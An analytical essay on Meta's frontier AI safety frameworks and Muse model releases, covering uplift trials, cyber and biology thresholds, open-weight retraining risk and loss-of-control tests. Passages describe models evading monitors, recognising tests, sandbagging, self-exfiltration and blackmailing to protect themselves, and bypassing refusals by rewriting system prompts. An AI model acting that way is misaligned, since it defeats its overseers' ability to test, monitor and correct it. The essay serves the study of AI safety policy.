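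They therefore ran a second analysis after seeing the results, pooling all five tasks in the study, which also included handling pipettes and measuring RNA. It estimated that novices were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper end by coincidence.) This interval is Bayesian, so if the statistical model is right, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying inside it. AI could have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely, and the analysis gives an 85.5% chance that it helped at all.

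Other results suggest that the AI gave some help. The AI group grew cells successfully more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But both groups rated YouTube the most useful single resource.

The result also describes models that have since been overtaken. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA task. Hong's team had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, and only 12 of them finished, which suggested that poor lab skills were the main obstacle. But many had ordered a mix of right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part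 could be as high as 41%, instead of 21%. Nobody can know how the others would have done with better advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2025 often gave wrong advice and that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that one such study should not serve as a baseline for AI systems in general, because they change quickly. This is awkward for open-weight developers, who may rely on a trial for a decision that lasts indefinitely.

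### Newer trials

Computer-based trials have found much larger effects than the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 biology novices, ten with no scientific background, worked through eight sets of questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The review contrasts this with the mixed results from laboratories, and with two earlier planning exercises, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, that found no significant uplift from the models available at the time. AI evidently improves people's answers to biology questions more easily than their laboratory work. A developer could therefore get a high or low estimate of the same model's uplift by choosing the kind of task.

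In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to settle such choices before collecting any data. They defined who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the plans must cover, and what makes uplift "material". It had to be both statistically significant and of meaningful size. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some had a model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

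The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Meta has never set a threshold for these weapons. Its 2025 framework left them out, and its 2026 framework lists them among emerging risks that need more research. However, the trial tested plans on paper and did not measure how much a better plan would help someone build a device.

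A control group without AI is also becoming hard to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Hong's team had to block AI summaries in search results, but four people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Meta's definition avoids this problem by letting the controls use AI, but it then measures a company's lead over its competitors.

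### What an interval means for a rule about "significant" uplift

Suppose that Hong's models had been a single open-weight model awaiting release under the 2025 framework. In statistics, "significant" describes a result that chance alone would rarely produce. By that standard the trial found no uplift, so the model could be released. In ordinary English the word means large or important, and the decision would depend on whether a 42% improvement is important, which Meta never said. A cautious reader of the same data would look at the top of the interval and refuse to release a model that might make novices 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

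Whether a model is released therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If Meta must show that a model gives significant uplift before holding it back, trials with low statistical power make release more likely. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A company that released a model whenever such a trial found no significant effect would release one that helpful almost two times in three.

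If Meta must show the absence of significant uplift, the same trial is inconclusive and the weights stay private. The 2025 text leaned towards this second reading, since a Moderate model was one that "would not provide significant uplift". The 2026 wording is stronger: a Moderate model must be one that "could not substantially contribute" to any scenario. An interval that reaches 2.62 is not evidence that a model could not contribute substantially. Neither document specifies how sure Meta has to be.

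Larger trials would help, but detecting small effects takes an impractical number of people. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 2,750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 8.6%, the 2 points in the invented rule, at the usual 5% significance level. Hong's team had 153 people in total and needed a laboratory for eight weeks. If the control group can use existing AI models, as Meta specifies, the difference will usually be smaller and the trial would need to be even larger. No company could check each of six 1.5-point steps this way before publishing the weights.

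Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial meant to help the company decide whether to release its Beam model. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus and scoring their plans against 14 criteria. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, although the company is running laboratory trials for more capable models. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant's score was a marked outlier, but still concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift". The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it could show at most that Beam helps novices no more than Kimi K3 does, and the sample was too small to show even that.

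## Meta's 2026 thresholds and the releases made under them

Meta's 2026 framework relies less on trials of that kind because it gives example scores for cybersecurity and biology. An outsider with a model's test results can use them to work out which risk level the model should have received and whether its safeguards were good enough. Meta has since released a series of models called Muse, some closed and some with open weights, and has published long safety assessments of the closed ones. Those assessments show how Meta applies its rules when it keeps control of a model, which is the easier case.

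### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta renamed the measure for each of its three risk levels. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" for a Critical model, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" for a High model, and "Release" became "Deploy" for a Moderate one.

The 2026 framework changes the label for the High level but keeps the same condition for release. Under both the 2025 and 2026 frameworks, Meta can release a High model only after mitigations have lowered the risk to Moderate. Under the old label, release was the exception, which might influence a close decision, but the test was no stricter.

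The Critical level changed more. Meta's 2025 framework required it to pause development and then look for safeguards. Now Meta may continue developing a Critical model with safeguards in place. Its table of thresholds requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define, but the explanation below the table requires safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower. Meta also concedes there that the security a Critical model needs, including restricting its weights to very few people, is incompatible with active development by a larger team. If Meta acted on this, a Critical rating would still stop most work on the model until the safeguards were ready.

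Meta softened the labels but made the High level easier to reach. A model now only needs to be a material factor in a threat scenario, and Meta usually assigns the level by testing a version without safeguards, so a model that refuses dangerous requests well will usually not get a lower rating for it. This matters for open weights because a determined downloader can make something close to the version without safeguards.

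### A model in the cyber test

Meta's cyber scenarios are breaking into a well-run organisation's network, automatically finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and large-scale fraud. Meta tests for the first two in two stages.

The first stage uses simple capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. Each has a single target, few defences and a solution of a few steps, and the model gets no hints. Meta measures the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds, a figure known as pass@10. If the model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, such as cryptography or web security, Meta rates it Moderate or lower and tests no further. If it reaches 75% in any category, it is provisionally High, and Meta will not deploy it as planned until it has finished more realistic tests. (One sentence in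 the framework states this rule the wrong way round, but the sentences after it make the intention clear.)

A score of 75% is a low bar when the model gets ten attempts at each puzzle. If a model had the same chance p of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would score 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 75% when p is only about 13%. The first stage therefore catches models that usually fail on any one attempt, which is sensible because a real attacker can also try ten times. The provisional rating is one of the strictest rules in the document, because Meta has to delay the release if it runs out of time for the realistic tests.

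The second stage is much harder. One of Meta's examples of a High result is a complete break-in to a corporate network of several machines, within ten attempts and without setting off standard alarms. The other is a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. A model that could do all but one part of a break-in would not meet the first example, though it might save a skilled criminal a great deal of work. Meta's realistic tests include automating any single step that currently holds attackers up, but its examples of a High result do not. Meta gives no score for fraud. It will work out what limits scammers today and set a threshold for each ability that might remove that limit.

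Muse Spark, which became the model behind the Meta AI assistant in April 2026, went through both stages. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, it scored 79.0% within ten attempts on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that the framework lists as a source of simple challenges. An overall score above 75% means that at least one category also scored above 75%, so Meta had to go on to the second stage. There, Muse Spark completed none of the ten multi-machine attacks set by Irregular, an outside evaluator. It was competent at reconnaissance and sometimes broke into the first machine, but could not move on to others.

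Meta rated the cyber risk Moderate, which fits its examples. But Irregular also set 27 tasks that each tested a single skill, and Muse Spark solved 19 of them, including 12 of the 16 on installing malicious tools and evading detection. Meta wrote in the same report that reliable performance on individual phases may meaningfully help attackers who can manage the other phases themselves. A stricter assessor could have used that sentence to argue for a High rating.

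Meta could no longer rule out a High rating for cyber risk with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model solved Cybench challenges in 92.9% of single attempts, up from 65.4%, and its success rate on the multi-machine attacks rose from zero to 0.5%. Meta added safeguards for the outside developers who would have access to the model from July. By Meta's account, then, its cyber rules led to changes for a more capable model within about three months.

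### The refusal scores for biology

For chemical and biological risk, Meta sets no capability score comparable to the 75%. It judges whether the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, and uses numbers only later, when it decides whether the safeguards on a High model are good enough.

Its example uses BioTIER, a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The version that Meta ran on Muse Spark contains 501 requests about specific dangerous pathogens and toxins, research methods that people could misuse, and information that could directly help someone cause a pandemic. Meta's criteria include refusing or harmlessly answering at least 80% of the requests. The minimum falls to 40% when testers disguise the requests with typical techniques for getting around safeguards.

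A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 20% of plain requests and up to 60% of requests under attack. On the 501 requests, that is up to 100 unsafe answers without an attack and 300 with one. An attacker can also repeat a request. If a model refused 40% of the time and each attempt were independent, it would refuse three times in a row only about 6% of the time.

There are reasons not to treat these numbers as the whole standard. One unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Meta also calls the figures illustrative, says it may raise them for riskier models or deployments, and separately promises that its models will consistently refuse under the best known attacks. On a hosted service, the company can notice a customer who repeatedly asks a forbidden question, so refusals are one safeguard among several and an 80% refusal rate may be tolerable. That monitoring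 is absent when people download the model and run it themselves.

The 80% minimum is also less lenient than it looks beside the refusal rates that Meta measured for other systems.

| System | Refusals per 100 BioTIER requests |
|---|---|
| Meta AI, running Muse Spark | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 13.3 |

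The comparison favors Meta, which tested its own finished product, with all its filters, against rivals' models without the extra protection their consumer apps may have. Harmless answers also count as safe under the criterion, so a model with a refusal rate below 80% does not necessarily fail. Still, two well-known open-weight models were so far below the minimum that they would probably need much more safety training to meet it.

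Muse Spark met the criterion. Meta AI also refused more than 90% of requests under each of five scripted attacks, such as wrapping the question in a poem. These attacks used fixed templates, and Meta says it may add ones that adapt to the model's replies. On a different test, covering harmful requests in general, attackers who adapted over several turns got past Muse Spark's safeguards 44.6% of the time. Meta announced the framework and its safety assessment of Muse Spark together, on 8 April, so it may well have known when it chose the 80% and 40% thresholds that the model would meet them.

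### Two readings for open weights

Meta's refusal scores apply to the model as released, but someone who downloads the weights can retrain it before using it. The 2026 framework supports two conclusions about whether this matters.

On the strict reading, the safeguards on a High model must hold against a person who retrains it. Meta says that mitigations should withstand attacks that are realistic for the planned kind of release, and that for open weights it "would additionally consider adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". It also says it will not deploy a High model externally without strong evidence that its safeguards resist attack well enough to reduce the risk to Moderate. On this reading, Meta should retrain a copy as an attacker would, and find that it is still Moderate, before releasing the weights.

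On the loose reading, good refusal rates are enough. Committing to "consider" an adversary doesn't commit Meta to safeguards that will defeat him, and the only numbers it gives are refusal rates on benchmark questions, including under "typical adversarial attacks". The mitigations it lists for biology are mainly refusals, either trained into the model or enforced by a separate system. Meta also says it may take into account the cost of an attack and the attacker's access to computing power, so it could decide that the people it is worried about would be unable to retrain a very large model.

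Which reading Meta follows matters because refusals have not survived retraining well, even when researchers designed them to. Meta's own testing suggests that an attacker may not even need to retrain a model. To measure what Muse Spark and three open-weight models knew about chemical and biological attacks, Meta's testers had to get past the models' refusals. They rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to define a new safety policy under which refusing was wrong. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can change its system prompt. The rewritten prompt cut refusals to a manageable level without noticeably worsening the answers, although one of the open-weight models kept refusing many requests.

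Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can hold up better, but it is unlikely to help a High model meet the strict test. If the filtering works, the model lacks the dangerous ability, and Meta's tests should rate it Moderate before any other safeguard is in place. When a model is High without safeguards and Moderate with them, the difference nearly always comes from refusals, filters or monitoring, all of which a downloader can remove. So on the strict reading, Meta could hardly ever publish the weights of a High model.

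Cyber risk leads to the same result, perhaps more firmly. The extra protections Meta lists for a model with strong hacking skills include classifiers, rate limits, identity checks and logs, which work only on a server that somebody controls. Filtering is also harder for cyber risk, because much of what makes a model good at attacking software also makes it good at writing and repairing software.

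The strict reading fits the text better. Meta put the clause about retraining among its general rules, which cover every type of risk, and offered the refusal scores only as an example for one type. Meta also promises to train a copy of the model to be more capable in the relevant field before it releases any weights, to find out how dangerous the model could become. It would make little sense to then judge the safeguards only on the untouched original. But Meta set no score for a retrained copy and did not say what such a test should involve, so if it adopted the loose reading, nobody could point to a number it had missed.

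### What the High rating did to Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed under the new rules, and Meta rated it High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. The main evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta built with the consultancy Faculty and outside specialists. Each task represents an obstacle that would normally stop an attacker, such as purifying a chemical agent or avoiding detection. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta treated an average of half the available points as "possibly enabling". Muse Spark reached this mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 planning and operations tasks. It was tested without tools or internet access, so Meta regards the scores as a lower bound.

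The strongest open-weight model that Meta used for comparison reached the same mark on 8, 9 and 12 tasks. Anyone could already download a model about as helpful as Muse Spark, and Meta still rated Muse Spark High. Under the 2025 framework, which measured uplift against people with existing AI models, Meta might have rated it Moderate. Meta was also cautious where it had doubts. It said it could not rule out that Muse Spark would help an attacker, but did not claim to have shown that it would.

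Meta says it responded to the rating by adding refusals on dangerous topics, measures to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. It also says it switched on chemical and biological safeguards before a small share of users tried early versions. If so, the framework constrained Meta, because it caused the company to change a model before release. But Meta might have done much the same anyway. A company that puts a chatbot in front of its social media users has strong reasons to stop it from giving advice on nerve agents. The model's refusal rate was also 98%, when 80% would have passed, which suggests that the framework was not Meta's only motive.

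Nobody outside Meta could download Muse Spark, so Meta assumed a user without access to the weights and said that its assessment did not cover malicious fine-tuning. That is reasonable for a closed model, and the framework requires no more, but the April report contains no evidence about what a retrained Muse Spark would do. Meta said in the report that it would publish additional reports if it deployed the model in a substantially different context.

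Muse Spark 1.1 kept the High rating for chemical and biological risk, and Meta again concluded that safeguards brought all the risks down to Moderate or lower. This assessment focused on developers who use the model through a paid interface. They can write their own system prompts and connect the model to tools, so they have more control than users of Meta AI, but Meta keeps the weights.

### The small open model and the delayed agent

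Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Meta distilled this 30-billion-parameter model from the larger Muse model, meaning that it trained the small model to imitate the big one (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). People can run Muse Glimmer on their own machines, and its permissive licence lets them modify it.

*Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's information page for the model, rates its chemical and biological risk as Moderate or lower. This rating could describe the model before or after safeguards. If Glimmer was Moderate before any safeguards, it lacks the abilities that worried Meta in Muse Spark, and removing its refusals would not make it dangerous. That is plausible for a much smaller model. If it was Moderate only after safeguards, the case for releasing it depends on whether they survive retraining. The rating alone does not show which is true,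 or that Meta trained a copy for greater ability, as the framework requires before any open release. In either case, a Moderate rating permits deployment, so the rating itself did not restrict the release.

A month later, in a post on 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had held back Muse for several months to work on safety and security. He cited the delay as proof that companies can slow down without being told to. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the delayed product as an advanced AI model. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent, which fits better with his remarks that people don't want agents that fail to do what they ask.

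Either way, the delay is weak evidence about the framework. Zuckerberg said that Meta had acted in the course of its ordinary work because doing so was right for people and for the company. He described pressure from customers, who avoid products they cannot trust, and from legal liability for harm. His post does not mention the framework, a threshold or a risk level. A several-month delay is a large sacrifice and may have made the product safer, but a company with no framework would face the same pressures. The delay also provides no evidence about retraining, since people who use an agent on Meta's servers do not have its weights.

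### Muse Spark with open weights

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as a model for programming and long automated tasks, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), an announcement from the machine-learning software project PyTorch.

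This release tests the two readings. Unless version 1.2 is less capable than 1.1, its chemical and biological risk was High before safeguards, and Meta probably could not rule out High cyber risk either. In July, Meta reduced those risks by combining refusals with monitoring for misuse over time, but only the refusals can be released with the weights.

According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta said that the open model had met its release criteria and had received extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them independently. Meta therefore took the difference between open and closed releases into account, and if its criteria were the reason for the extra training, they changed the model. But retraining has removed this kind of safeguard from earlier models. Extra safety training makes a model refuse more unsafe requests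 on the day of release, which satisfies the loose reading. The strict reading would require Meta to show that the training outlasts an attempt to undo it.

Neither Mint nor CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* gives a risk level for Muse Spark Open or a result from a retrained copy. Both belong in a preparedness report, the safety assessment that Meta promises for each release of a frontier model. Meta cites moving a model from closed deployment to open release as an example of a change that calls for an updated report. The report should state the model's risk level, explain why Meta considers the safeguards adequate and describe how hard Meta tried to break them.

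It is also not entirely clear which rules Meta applied. Mint reported that the criteria came from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which is not the title of the April document. Mint may have been referring loosely to that document, or the name may belong to a newer one, perhaps connected with the safety criteria that Meta's board was to define under plans SiliconANGLE reported in August. If the framework is newer, the choice between the strict and loose readings of the April text may no longer matter.

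Meta could still defend the release under the clause on cost by arguing that few attackers can handle a model of this size, but its own publicity makes this argument harder. Mint reports that the model can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Retraining takes considerably more hardware, but PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning on the day of release, and a single group with enough of it could share its altered version with people who own only the two desktops.

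Meta's better defence might be that an equally helpful open-weight model was already available, as its April tests suggested for chemical and biological tasks. But in April Meta did not treat a rival's existence as a reason to rate Muse Spark lower.

Outside researchers can now check part of this. They have the weights, and SecureBio supplies BioTIER on request, so they can train a copy of the model to stop refusing, measure how much effort that takes and compare the copy's refusal rate with the 80% in Meta's example. They cannot easily repeat the 44 tasks behind the original High rating, which Meta ran on an isolated computer cluster because they contain sensitive information.

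## Misalignment, autonomy and AI self-improvement

The biology and hacking tests described so far measure how much a model helps a person who means harm. A model could also be dangerous when nobody means harm. It may be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend. It may act autonomously for hours or days, so nobody notices a serious mistake in time. Or it may do AI research so well that more capable models arrive faster than anyone can test them. Meta's 2025 framework had no threshold for any of these dangers. The 2026 framework has several, but they are much better suited to a model that Meta runs itself than to one that people download.

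### What the 2025 framework left out

All six catastrophic outcomes on Meta's 2025 list involved cyberattacks, fraud, or chemical and biological weapons. In the same document's passage on testing models, Meta said it would account for abilities "such as automated AI R&D" because they might make a model easier to enhance. METR describes this as elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, and notes that Meta did not treat automated research as a danger of its own. Meta likewise named deception as something that could make test results unreliable, but did not consider what a deceptive model might do after release.

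Meta's definitions made the omission almost inevitable. In the 2025 text, a threat scenario described how "threat actors", meaning governments, groups and individuals, might achieve a catastrophic outcome. This excluded an AI system that acted against the wishes of everyone using it. The 2026 definition includes threat actors only where they are relevant.

The Center for AI Policy immediately criticized this gap. It credited Meta with considering attackers other than governments, but objected that the framework covered only misuse. It also found it strange that Meta neglected agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when experts expected them to be a major trend of 2025. The criticism is right about misuse but overstated about agents. Meta's fraud scenario required a model to automate an entire scam, and Meta proposed to look for the ability to do long-term planning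 with tools. The framework therefore covered agents used as tools for criminals, but not agents that cause disasters their owners never wanted.

Several closed developers had by then published thresholds for such dangers. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed five frameworks. The institute expects superhuman AI to end in disaster. According to the paper, OpenAI's framework of December 2023 placed fully autonomous self-replication at its highest risk level, and Anthropic's policy of March 2025 prescribed stronger safeguards for models that passed a threshold for autonomous AI research. On 4 February 2025, a day after Meta's framework appeared, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its own would address "the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control".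 It set one level of reasoning ability at which a model might undermine control if nobody added safeguards, and another at which automated monitoring would no longer suffice. DeepMind also had a threshold for AI research but classed it as misuse, whereas Collman and colleagues argue that the main danger comes from the laboratories' own work. By December 2025, eight of the twelve companies in METR's comparison listed autonomy, automated AI research or loss of control as a risk. Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 did not. Openness doesn't explain the difference, since Microsoft and xAI had also published weights and did list such risks.

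### Four criteria and what they kept out

Meta kept its list of risks short because it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and doubted that the technology it was building would pose the other risks. In early 2025 this was a reasonable way to use a limited number of testers. But urgency was not among the four criteria Meta published for including a risk.

To make Meta's list, a risk had to meet four conditions. It had to be plausible, meaning Meta could trace a causal path to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that testers could simulate. It had to be catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It had to be net new, the condition whose baseline caused problems earlier. And it had to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people would feel the effects immediately or have no feasible way to prevent them.

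Loss of control seems to meet three of Meta's criteria. It could be catastrophic, it cannot happen without advanced AI, and permanent loss of control has no remedy. The criterion it failed was probably the one that requires Meta to be able to simulate the threat. Meta can simulate a criminal who uses a model to break into a network, because the criminal's aims are known and testers can play the part. It is much harder to simulate a model that deceives its developers, because the simulation is itself a test and a sufficiently deceptive model might behave well in it. The criterion therefore works worst for this danger, where good test results are the weakest evidence of safety.

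Collman and colleagues object more broadly that failing to find a causal path to a harm does not show that no path exists. They accept that an unsuccessful search is some evidence of safety, but they criticise Meta for excluding every scenario it could not trace in advance and treating those scenarios as if they carried no risk. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including a figure for causes that nobody has anticipated, even if that figure is a guess. Such a guess could affect whether a company goes on building larger models, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for a different decision than a 0.2% chance. It would be less useful for choosing between two models, because it would not show which was more dangerous. A company under commercial pressure would also tend to guess low.

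The fourth criterion excluded gradual harms. Suppose a power company lets an AI system make more and more of its decisions. The staff check every decision at first, then a sample, and after some years nobody remembers how to run the grid without the system. People never experience a catastrophe, and for most of that time the company could still reverse course. Because the harm is not instantaneous and does not become irremediable until late, a developer applying the criterion strictly would start to worry only when it was too late to act.

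The 2025 text did not mention such cases. In 2026 Meta added that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly remediable, that these "remain serious", and that it handles them through other safety processes. Meta is now more candid, but it gives outsiders no threshold for judging whether those processes work.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, credit Meta and OpenAI with publishing criteria for which risks to cover, but point out that neither explained why the risks it left out did not meet them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, explained that it excluded autonomy and self-replication because studies of them lacked mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would occur. Meta may have had the same reason, but did not say so.

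### Loss of control in the 2026 framework

Meta kept the four criteria in 2026, apart from the change to "net new", but loss of control now met them because Meta described the outcome differently. It looked for safeguards that would have to fail on many different routes to catastrophe, rather than listing the catastrophes themselves, many of which it thinks nobody can foresee. It chose two safeguards that it believed it could measure. The resulting loss-of-control outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour during operation.

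This approach solves much of the simulation problem. Testers cannot stage the end of human control, but they can check whether a model behaves the same way inside and outside a test. The approach relies on an assumption, which Meta states in a footnote, that catastrophic harm will eventually follow if an AI system stops performing as intended. Without this assumption, a failed monitor would count as a technical fault rather than a catastrophic outcome. Nobody has shown that the assumption is true, but it is cautious because it lets Meta act before any harm occurs.

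Meta tests for each outcome in two stages. A "capability checkpoint" uses fairly simple tasks, and any model that reaches at least one checkpoint moves on to harder, more realistic tasks.

| What could go wrong | Checkpoint | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI development outruns Meta's testing | The model consistently completes, on its own, software tasks that take a professional two hours or more | The model completes research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at Meta, or AI progress speeds up substantially |
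| Behaviour in tests does not predict behaviour in use | The model performs very differently on important tests when evaluators try to bring this out | The model recognises tests and adapts to them consistently without detection |
| Monitoring fails during operation | The model does a main task and a conflicting side task together, almost as well as it does one task | The model does the same while consistently defeating the monitors |

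If a model reaches no checkpoint, Meta rates it Moderate or lower and requires no specific safeguards. If the harder tests suggest that it could substantially contribute to one of these failures, Meta does more analysis to decide between High and Critical. In the last two rows, Meta also treats a model as able to escape detection if the company "cannot rule out" that ability with reasonable confidence. This puts the burden of proof on Meta, which the 2025 framework's wording about uplift never clearly did.

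The section is weaker than the cyber rules because Meta states no equivalent of the provisional High rating, which delays a deployment until the harder tests are complete, and because it offers few safeguards. Its "near-term mitigation strategies" are to expand detection systems, keep models monitorable as they improve, track the effect of automated research on the pace of progress, and prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Most of these are research projects. A few months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had found that companies across the industry typically described open research questions instead of loss-of-control safeguards.

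### The two-hour checkpoint

METR publishes the best-known estimates of how long a software task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. A later correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which would still leave GPT-5 at nearly three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

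These figures are not directly comparable with Meta's checkpoint, because Meta requires consistent success and METR's headline figure is based on success only half the time. But a model that completes half of 12-hour tasks will probably complete most two-hour ones, so the leading closed models had very likely passed the checkpoint by the time Meta published it in April 2026, and open-weight models a few months behind them would soon do so.

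A low checkpoint is reasonable because, if every leading model reaches it, all of them will at least go on to the harder tests. But the checkpoint does not hold any model back by itself. Meta announced in April that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy needed to pose these risks. That could mean Muse Spark failed the two-hour test, or that it passed but fell short on research work.

Whether the section constrains Meta therefore depends on the harder tests. Meta's standard in those tests is the work of a senior research engineer. In the versions METR quotes, Anthropic's threshold is fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, and OpenAI's High level is a model as useful as giving every member of its research staff a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Meta's bar sounds higher, but it covers representative tasks while Anthropic's covers the whole job, so a model might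 reach either one first.

Meta gives an unusually exact definition of its second sign of danger, that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model must saturate at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period in each of several important fields, such as mathematical reasoning and scientific knowledge, and must do so within six months of each benchmark's public release. A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so well that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between strong models.

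An outsider can check most of this, which is rare in these documents. But the definition contains no historical rate. If benchmarks had always lasted five months, a model that saturated new ones in five months would meet the definition even though progress had not sped up. The result also depends on the people who write the benchmarks. If they respond to faster progress by writing much harder questions, each benchmark may last a year, and Meta would record no acceleration just when progress was fastest. OpenAI's Critical level avoids both problems because it is defined by a major model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But only OpenAI can decide what counts as an equivalent improvement.

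Neither measure quite matches the danger Meta describes, which is that new abilities appear faster than its evaluators can test for them. This could happen at an ordinary pace of progress if Meta had too few evaluators, and a very large evaluation team might keep up even if progress were much faster.

### Limits on lying and misbehaviour

Meta also plans to test propensities, or how a model tends to behave, because a model that is able to cause harm may not be likely to do so. It gives two example limits: a model that has reached the checkpoint for two-hour software tasks or for hiding a malicious side task should score at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. MASK measures honesty by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Agent Misalignment probably refers to a set of simulated workplaces that Anthropic published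 in 2025, in which an agent can harm its employer, for instance through blackmail, to protect itself or its goal.

Both limits are loose. If the MASK score is the share of answers that are not lies, a model could lie in 60% of cases and still meet Meta's limit. xAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires a dishonesty rate below one in two. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives MASK scores of 90.3 for GPT-5.4, 89.1 for Muse Spark, 82.5 for the Contemplating version, 82.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five meet Meta's limit, but Gemini would fail xAI's if both companies count lies in the same way. Meta calls its threshold figures illustrative, may revise them and will weigh them with other evidence, so the limits are perhaps best understood as minimums that any serious product should easily exceed.

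Writing about xAI's use of MASK, Collman and colleagues argue that a high score shows only that testers found little dishonesty on one set of questions, and that a company still has to explain why the honesty would carry over to other situations. Their point is stronger for Meta's limits, which apply partly to models that can hide what they are doing. Meta acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, and says it takes this into account when judging its results.

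### Dangers still without a threshold

Meta describes some further dangers as "emerging" because it considers the methods for testing them too immature. One group concerns containment. A model might exploit a security flaw to copy its own weights out of the company (self-exfiltration), acquire money or computing power for itself, or replicate autonomously by setting up further copies of itself. Another group concerns the erosion of human oversight. People may become unable to understand, review or override an AI system's decisions because their organisation depends on it, it produces more than they can check, or their own skills have faded. Meta also lists radiological and nuclear weapons, and attacks on people or infrastructure with autonomous machines such as drone swarms.

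Meta sets no risk level for emerging dangers, so its framework requires no action if a model turns out to pose one. OpenAI also put self-replication at its top risk level in 2023 but later moved it to a list of research topics, along with undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests. Meta goes further than OpenAI on underperformance because it has a threshold for models that adapt to evaluations.

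The erosion of oversight may be the hardest risk to move off the list. Meta says it can happen gradually, and the fourth criterion still excludes gradual harms unless they cannot be remedied. Better tests alone would therefore not settle whether it belongs in the framework.

### When nobody is monitoring

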